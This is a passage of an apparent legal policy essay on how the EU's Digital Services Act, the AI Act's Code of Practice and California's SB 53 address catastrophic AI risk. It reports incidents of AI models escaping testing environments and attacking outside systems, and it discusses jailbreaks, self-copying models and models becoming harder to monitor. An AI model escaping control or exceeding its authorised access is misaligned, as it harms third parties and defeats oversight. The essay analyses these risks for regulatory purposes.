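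Rules on illegal content fit ChatGPT less well. A social network can delete an illegal post so that nobody else sees it. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, so a trusted flagger would usually not see it, and deleting it would not stop the model from writing something similar for the next user. To prevent that, OpenAI has to change the model or its filters. Users can sometimes get around filters by rephrasing a request or setting it in a role-play. This is known as jailbreaking, and researchers have automated it.

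It is uncertain whether the DSA's system for reporting illegal content applies to ChatGPT's answers. The system applies only to hosts, and lawyers still dispute whether a search engine is a host. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts and custom GPTs, but concede that its output does not meet the definition. They also leave open whether the DSA's liability shield makes sense for a service that produces its own content. So although OpenAI is now subject to the DSA's most demanding tier of rules, it may not have to provide the simple reporting system that Hacker and colleagues wanted in 2023.

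A chatbot is easy to inspect from outside. The Commission bought toys from Temu to check whether they were safe, and it could test ChatGPT by posing as a 13-year-old or asking when the polls close. Officials would need to ask each question many times because the answers vary, but this costs very little.

Some scholars think platform law suits chatbots better than laws written for AI. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that generative AI is the next step after search engines and social media, and that calling it a revolution distracts from familiar problems. A few global companies control what people read, personalised answers trap them in echo chambers, and local newspapers and other traditional gatekeepers lose influence. Abiri wants regulation to make these companies "trusted and trustworthy", as good media institutions are. On this view, even putting chatbots in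 the AI Act's "high-risk" category would do little good. It would force a developer to improve its training data but not to change its advertising-based business model, and the extra costs might make advertising revenue more tempting. The DSA at least sets duties according to a company's reach and opens the company's moderation and advertising to scrutiny.

The argument is persuasive about advertising, which has since arrived in ChatGPT, but less persuasive as a contrast between two kinds of law. Abiri criticises the AI Act for relying on risk management, yet the DSA's core duties for the largest services are also to assess and mitigate risks. Abiri also concedes that risk regulation works well for preventing crises in national security and public health, so the article gives no reason to rely on media law to prevent them. The comparison with media also fits some uses of AI much better than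 others, and it does not fit a model that breaks into a company's network.

### Could "public security" cover weapons and cyberattacks?

The DSA's list of systemic risks, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, includes negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". If "public security" covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI must assess whether people could use ChatGPT to prepare them.

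A narrow reading of "public security" would rest on the phrase's placement alongside elections and public debate, which suggests that legislators were thinking of unrest and disinformation. The European Board for Digital Services' 2026 report gives public security its own heading but puts it in the same section as elections. The report drew on risk assessments from 25 services, none of them a standalone chatbot, so it offers little evidence of how regulators would treat one.

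The broad reading is more convincing. The wording doesn't limit public security to speech, and the DSA's emergency procedure also applies to serious threats to "public security or public health", which would be a strange pairing if "public security" meant only disinformation. Lorente and Gardhouse include phishing and the design of biological threats among ChatGPT's public security risks, because users have got past its safeguards on such subjects. Even on the narrow reading, a pandemic caused with ChatGPT's help would harm public health, which the DSA lists separately.

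The choice between these readings is partly political. Griffin, a legal scholar at Sciences Po, argues that the DSA's risk categories are so broad that turning them into procedures involves contestable political decisions. The Commission could therefore interpret "public security" broadly or narrowly. Under a broad reading, it could ask OpenAI for its tests of biological and hacking abilities and for evidence that its safeguards resist jailbreaks.

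Checking ChatGPT's answers would be much harder than checking a toy. Officials can pull a toy apart to look for loose pieces, but to test whether a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen work, they would need specialists and secure laboratories, or would have to rely heavily on OpenAI's own tests. The law also does not define how much help with a weapon is too much. A typical investigation takes 18 to 24 months by Verfassungsblog's estimate, so OpenAI might have replaced the model several times before the Commission could fine it for a breach.

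### Dangers outside the public service

Even the broad reading covers only risks that come from ChatGPT or its related systems. If an AI agent in ChatGPT attacked someone's computers while carrying out an ordinary user's request, the DSA could cover it, because a company must assess risks from how its service functions as well as from what users do with it. But the Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation, so there was no public service to assess. There would also be no public service to assess if OpenAI used a model only for its own research.

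Training is a partial exception. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the Commission can look into a model's design, including its training data, because the design shapes the answers users get. Such an inquiry might reveal a lot about how OpenAI builds its models. However, the Commission would be examining training as a cause of ChatGPT's risks, after putting the service under supervision. The special duties do not require OpenAI to ask permission before training a more powerful model, or to report having trained one.

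Other businesses can also build apps that send requests directly to OpenAI's models through its API. Each app is a separate service with its own user count, and it may be too small for the special duties or outside the DSA altogether. Someone could use the API to plan an attack without ever opening ChatGPT. The Commission could try to call the API a "related system", but that seems hard to justify when its only link to ChatGPT is that both run the same model.

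The gap is widest for model theft. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who stole a copy could run it on their own computers without OpenAI's filters or monitoring. Improving ChatGPT's safeguards would not affect a stolen copy, and the DSA's risk duties do not clearly require OpenAI to protect the weights. The EU regulates the underlying models through a separate law, the AI Act.

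## How does the EU AI Act regulate the most capable models?

The AI Act fills several of the gaps that the DSA leaves. Its strictest rules apply to the trained model itself, whether people use it in ChatGPT or in another company's app, and they require the developer to protect it from theft. But the Act's method is much like the DSA's. The Commission identifies the most important models, and their developers assess the risks, reduce them and report back. Palumbo points out in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* that both laws leave this work to private companies and make the Commission the only supervisor.

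### Which models face the strictest rules

Developers of any general-purpose model must meet some requirements on transparency and copyright. Only models "with systemic risk" bring the heavier duties, so a lot depends on what that phrase means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three elements in the definition, which is in Article 3(65):

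- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other businesses build on it.

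Article 51 provides two ways to classify a model. Technical tests can show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that many people criticise.

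Hacker and colleagues argue that capability alone should not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose none. This is a reasonable reading of the Act but slightly worrying, since anyone who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Platforms, by contrast, report how many users they already have, so the AI Act is better suited to dangers that arise before a model has any users.

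Article 55 sets the developer's main duties, which are to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Most of the detail is in a separate code.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), contains ten commitments. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a presumption of conformity, but under the chapter's terms adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore still find a signatory in breach.

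Developers must always assess four risks, as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must complete this whole cycle before release. It also runs lighter tests during training, at points it chooses, such as after using a certain amount of computing power.

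The decision depends on "risk tiers", which the developer defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. To take an invented example, a company might set one tier for biological weapons at helping a novice copy a known pathogen and a higher one at helping an expert design a new one. The developer must plan safeguards for each tier, forecast when its models will reach the next one, and leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the model. It may then develop, release or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

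On paper, this is much stronger than the DSA's rule on new features, but the company that wants to release the model also decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster, so it does little about a company's incentive to accept too much risk. Palumbo criticizes both laws for delegating political discretion. That criticism seems especially apt here, because how much risk of mass death Europeans should accept is a highly political question.

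The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report gives the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office could learn a lot from this about how much AI is speeding up AI research, on which the public evidence conflicts. The developer may redact only what national security laws require, but the public gets at most a summary.

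The AI Office receives the report by the day of release. If a company acting in good faith sends an interim version first, the office can let it deliver the full one up to 15 business days after release, so officials could easily be reading about a model's dangers after millions of people have started using it.

The Code also requires developers to protect their models from theft. They must decide which attackers to defend against, including their own staff, and choose security measures to match. They are exempt if a more capable model is already free to download, in which case a thief would gain little.

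The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, Euronews reported in August 2025. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act still binds non-signatories that offer such models in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way. They may also find it easier to dispute which risks they need to assess, because the Code mentions loss of control and weapons but Article 3(65) does not.

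### What the AI Office can do and has done

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them took effect a year later. In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement against model developers still began on schedule, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

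The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. That percentage is half the DSA's maximum.

The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is serious and appears much easier to use than the DSA's blocking procedure, but it has two limits that matter for existential risk. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Withdrawal also only removes a model from the European market, so a company in California could keep using it for its own research.

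The Commission prefers to begin with talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems to be when the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, publicly confirmed the requests. One set dealt with safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

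The issue became more urgent over the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face and tests in which Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

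OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. In early November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

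Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Companies cannot report information they do not have, even when the law requires them to report incidents.

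The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. Officially, it has only asked for information, and by early December it had not fined anyone or restricted a model under these rules. Still, five or six months from an incident to a formal case would be quick by DSA standards. Imposing a penalty would be harder, partly because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

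### Models that never reach the market

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the duties fall on a "provider", which a company becomes by placing a model on the EU market. A company that tests a model it does not intend to release may therefore have no duties for that model. According to the commentary, OpenAI's models were in this position when they attacked Hugging Face.

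There are good arguments that the Act also applies before a model is released. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models, and it is hard to see how they could do that only after release. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code is clearer, because its commitments cover the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and where it uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails.

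The Commission's case looks fairly strong for a model that was already on sale when the test took place, or that the company later released. It is weakest for a model that a company keeps permanently for its own use. Such models may matter most for loss of control, because a developer might well hold back its most capable system and use it to build the next one. If the exemption covers them, a company could escape the rules by deciding that a model was too dangerous to release.

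### What counts as a "serious incident"?

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of one is surprisingly narrow. According to the text quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
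- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must therefore have already happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds this odd in a law built around risk, which normally means harm that might happen. It also notes a confusion between AI systems, which the definition covers, and AI models, which Article 55 is about.

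If a model copied itself to an outside server and engineers found and deleted the copy an hour later, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because no one was killed and nothing was damaged. But a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about such a near miss more than almost anything else.

The Code may not fix the problem. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule expressly includes a model that copies itself out of the company's control. But the Act defines "serious incident", and its definition again prevails, so a company could argue that the five-day rule applies only if the breach also caused one of the harms listed in that definition.

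The rules on near misses are weaker. A developer must update its Model Report if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the AI Office would then learn of it. However, the developer decides whether a near miss meets that test, and the Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing the update. Draft guidance on incidents from the European Commission (2025) covers high-risk systems and leaves out the duty on model developers, so it does not help. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel, which may be a better source of information about near misses than the companies' reports.

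The obvious remedy is for legislators to amend the definition to include escapes and attempted escapes, even if they cause no harm. OpenAI and Anthropic reported this summer's incidents, so the gap has not yet prevented the AI Office from learning about the best-known cases. It will matter more when a company does not want to report an incident.

### Does the DSA define systemic risk better?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh think that the older law does a better job of identifying systemic risk. The term comes from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others until the whole system stops working. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they derive four criteria:

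- The harm is large in scale and scope.
- It affects society collectively, beyond the sum of the harms to individuals.
- It may be irreversible.
- It is complex and hard to predict, because failures can cascade from one part of a system to another.

They also describe four levels at which such risks arise. A single model may repeat the same error in hiring, lending and every other field that relies on it. Several models may fail together because they learned from similar data. A model and a platform may amplify each other, as when xAI's Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent and X spread them. Institutions such as police forces may build a model's faults into their decisions.

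The DSA lists kinds of harm that the largest platforms must look for, whatever technology causes them. Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues interpret this to mean that frontier models must pose a significantly higher risk than older ones. Newer models invent facts less often than older ones, so false answers are hard to classify as a systemic risk under the Act, even if many people believe them. Yet the DSA clearly covers false answers about an election on a very large service.

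They also object to the requirement that a systemic risk affect the EU market, since discrimination is wrong whether or not it harms markets. They propose defining systemic risk broadly and stating separately which developers must follow the rules. This would make the law clearer without necessarily burdening small companies.

For risks on the scale of extinction, however, the AI Act does better than the DSA. Hacker and colleagues compare the two laws on discrimination, false answers and environmental damage, which are not risks on that scale. The DSA never mentions loss of control or weapons of mass destruction, so a regulator has to fit them under "public security" or "public health". The Code names both and requires signatories to assess them for every covered model. The Act's focus on risks linked to advanced models matters little here, because the most worrying capabilities tend to appear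 in those models first, as they did in AISI's hacking test. The requirement that a risk have a significant impact on the EU market doesn't exclude extinction, which would certainly meet it.

Some of their criticism does apply to the Act. An older model may no longer count as one of the "most advanced" when better ones appear, even though it can help make a pathogen just as well as before. The Act's focus on individual models is also poorly suited to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, in which more than 700 agents worked together. And if people gradually hand power over to AI, there may be no particular model to assess. The fourth level, where institutions come to depend on AI, describes that danger better than either law does.

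The two laws also overlap in a way that could weaken the AI Act. Under one of its recitals, a model built into a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties, because the service already manages its risks under the DSA. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Now that ChatGPT is a very large search engine, OpenAI could try to rely on the presumption. A broad reading of "public security" in the DSA might then backfire by leaving fewer risks to the AI Act's more specific rules. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies assess both sets of risks together.

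They also report that earlier critics called the AI Act's duties "risk theatre", which creates an appearance of control while leaving it uncertain which risks count. For extinction-scale risks, the criticism about uncertainty is mostly wrong, because the Code is quite specific about what to assess. The criticism about the appearance of control is harder to dismiss, because the developer defines the tiers, judges the results and sends in the report as it releases the model. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

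The AI Office has the legal power to do this, but it may not have enough staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by one of those groups, Pour Demain, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission finishes its test environments and regularly uses them to check what developers report, the charge of theatre will be much weaker.

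## Should the law single out services by users, models by computing power, or companies?

No regulator has the staff to examine every chatbot and model, so each law has a trigger, a test that decides who must follow its strictest rules. The DSA uses a service's number of users. The AI Act and the new American state laws use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, and California's also uses the developer's revenue. Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers use these numbers instead and hope that they rise with it.

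### Users and revenue

The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users is a proxy for reach, which makes sense for the harms the law was meant to address. If a feed makes one teenager in a thousand miserable, doubling its audience roughly doubles the number harmed. The risk of catastrophe doesn't scale this way, because a single user with a working recipe for a pathogen may be enough to cause one.

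Companies report their own user counts, but ChatGPT's was so far above the threshold that even a large error would not have changed the result. The more serious problem with a user threshold is that a model can be dangerous even if it has no users.

Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay lawyers and safety staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates (companies under the same control). The law's stated reason is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million in an earlier draft to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

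A revenue threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it misses a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing. It also relies on the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales rise sharply in March stays below the threshold until January. California reduces these problems by using revenue only to separate heavier duties from lighter ones. A developer with little revenue must still publish basic facts about a very large model and report critical safety incidents.

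### Computing power

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois passed laws inspired by California's.

A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, but it has advantages. A developer plans a large training run well ahead, so it knows before starting whether it will cross the threshold, and nobody has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would inform the choice of safeguards. The AI Act works roughly like this, since its threshold creates a presumption.

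Thresholds based on computing power have a problem: the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If, for example, better methods cut it to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Developers have also found ways to improve models outside the main training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to "think" before answering and which did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at both, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also improve when they have more time to think, so a model's capability depends partly on how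 much computing power its user pays for. A count that stops at the end of training does not include this added computing power. GPT-5 later used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered, but would also exclude even more of the small, capable models that the threshold already misses.

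Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. It is also unclear whether all customer use counts as training if the model keeps learning from it. Legislators could answer these questions, but each state might answer them differently, and a company near the threshold would have good reason to prefer the answer that keeps it below.

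### Measured capability

The law could also regulate models according to what they can do. This trigger is the closest to the danger itself, and the AI Act allows for it alongside the compute threshold. But a model's abilities emerge during training, so nobody can measure them in advance, and experts disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous. Worse, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings regulation, and for now governments depend on developers to look.

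OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed using pretraining loss, which is easier to measure, as a basis for limits that companies would agree among themselves. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

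The figures bear him out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the losses of several OpenAI models next to their scores on an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

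A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into units in its own way and trains on different data. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

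### Three cases

Some invented examples show how differently these triggers work.

The first is a companion chatbot with 60 million EU users. It took 10^24 operations to train, struggles with school mathematics and brings in $100 million a year. The second is a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is better at hacking than any product on sale. Its developer earns $20 billion a year and uses the model only for its own research. The third is a small model from a start-up with $5 million in revenue. The start-up trained it to imitate the answers of a much larger model, a technique called distillation. The training took 2 × 10^24 operations, and the small model is nearly as good at biology as the larger one.

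| Trigger | Popular, weak chatbot | Capable internal model | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million EU users | Caught, if it is legally a platform or search engine | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 operations | Missed | Over the line, but the AI Act may not apply before release | Missed |
| 10^26 operations | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| $500 million revenue | Missed | Caught | Missed |
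| Measured capability | Missed | Caught, if the developer tests it and shares the results | Caught, if anyone tests it |

The user threshold covers only the chatbot, which is the least likely of the three systems to cause a catastrophe. California's law deals best with the internal model, because it expressly covers the risks of internal use.

Only a capability test identifies the distilled model. California's compute count includes the original training run and any later changes to the model, but does not mention computing power spent on a different model whose answers served as training data. The legislature knew it was leaving a gap of this kind, and acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require another law.

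### What Anthropic's figures mean for California's law

The compute threshold can miss even the leading companies' best models. This month, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and many with much less, as IT之家 reports. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic did not get a total below the threshold by leaving that stage out.

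The consequences depend on the definitions in SB 53. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer".

Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so one model over the threshold is enough to make it a large frontier developer. The word "most" suggests that there were exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that they include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models. The law therefore probably covers the company.

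SB 53 still leaves out most of a company's models, because its main duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the frontier threshold, or include that model in its safety framework. If the model escaped and someone died as a result, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report the incident.

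If a developer instead kept every model just under the compute threshold, it would not count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because the law applies the revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute test. Even with the best models in the world and $50 billion in sales, it would have no obligations under these California rules.

California counts computing power cumulatively, so if a developer builds each new version of a model on the last one, the count for later versions includes the computing power used for earlier ones. Some Claude models might exceed California's threshold when counted this way, depending on how Anthropic calculated its figures. Europe's lower threshold should cover more of them either way, since a model trained with just under 10^26 operations uses almost ten times that threshold, and the Commission can also designate models that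 fall below it.

Critics of compute thresholds mostly worried that the thresholds would soon cover too many models. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold lawmakers set in 2025, but the opposite has happened, at least at Anthropic.

The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell in advance that it will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold does well on the second criterion but badly on the third, because outsiders could only guess at Claude's compute figures until Anthropic chose to disclose some information about them. The department can only make recommendations, and legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft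 that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would single out companies by their spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They are open to a different figure and suggest that counting only spending on computing power might also work. Ball later worked in the White House science office and then joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

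Their main practical argument is that companies change more slowly than models. A new training method can make a compute threshold obsolete in a few months. But the list of firms spending billions on AI is short and fairly stable, and a legislator with no technical background can understand it.

They also think many of the risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the algorithm behind its next system, hire a saboteur, or disband the committee responsible for preventing both. Hundreds of small models working together may be more dangerous than one large one, and the Hugging Face attack makes this more plausible. A company might also own a capable agent with no information about pathogens and a weak model with a lot of it, which become dangerous only when someone connects them. Regulators who examine each model separately could approve both.

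Regulating the company also means that lawmakers don't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and give them new tools, so if the law required a report on each new model, lawmakers would have to specify which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in any of its systems, and separately when it makes a major decision that could greatly increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

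They compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system seems more like a bank's product than a pill, since its safety depends on its developer continuing to defend it against new attacks.

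This is much like platform regulation, which also judges how well a company manages risk. But the DSA's special duties apply to OpenAI only through ChatGPT. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would still supervise the company, but without requiring it to have a popular product. In the examples above, it would cover the developer of the internal model before that model had any outside users.

California's SB 53 partly applies the same idea. It requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased models, which concern the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider using a model as the trigger for regulating a company's activities generally a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 uses a model as the trigger, but it mostly limits the duties to models above the compute threshold. The simplest fix would be to extend the duties to all of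 a covered company's advanced general-purpose models.

### New entrants, restructured firms and open weights

A spending trigger could miss a new company that reaches the frontier cheaply. This is more plausible given Anthropic's figures, which show that some leading models need less computing power than the law assumed. Spending is still a better test than revenue, because a start-up has to spend its investors' money to build a model even if it sells nothing. Lawmakers could add other signs of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed state initiative, includes among its criteria a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than 500 AI staff. These would catch most well-funded newcomers, but not a small team that found a way to build a frontier model with little money.

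Companies could also split themselves up so that no part spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several remedies, such as the common control tests in banking law, which treat firms under one owner as a single firm. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Their reply is convincing, and SB 53 already combines affiliates' revenue. Disputes over what counts as AI research are more likely, especially at a company like Google that does many other things. But the leading developers spend so much that they would probably exceed the threshold under any reasonable definition.

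Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest problem for this approach. A law can make a large developer assess the risks before it releases the weights, but it has much less influence over the thousands of people who later retrain the model or distil it into a smaller one, none of whom will have spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also argue, reasonably, that the largest developers will still need supervision, because new dangers will tend to appear at those companies first.

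In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a recommendation that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would partly avoid the problem. The standards would cover the start-up with the distilled model, but they would also impose costs on thousands of harmless firms, which the revenue threshold was meant to prevent.

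A narrower option is to add a capability trigger for developers not otherwise covered, giving them some of the same duties if their model clearly shows a specified dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this may be worth considering, with caution. Small developers would still have a reason not to test their own models. If a model's weights are open, a regulator can download it and run the tests without the developer's cooperation, but by then anyone else can download it too.

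## Which assumptions of platform regulation fail for catastrophic risk?

Identifying the right companies to regulate helps only if their duties suit the danger. The DSA's duties rest on assumptions that legislators rarely had to spell out, because they are roughly true of social networks and online shops. Six of these assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI. Lawmakers could fix some of the resulting problems by amending the DSA, but others would need a different kind of law.

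### Harm comes from public use

Platform law treats a service as harmless until people use it, which is why its strictest duties begin at 45 million users. But a frontier developer is usually the first serious user of its own model. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that the models companies use internally will usually be more capable than the public ones. These internal models may also have fewer safeguards, especially during tests of the limits of what they can do. The gap between internal and public models could grow if companies use their best models to speed up their research.

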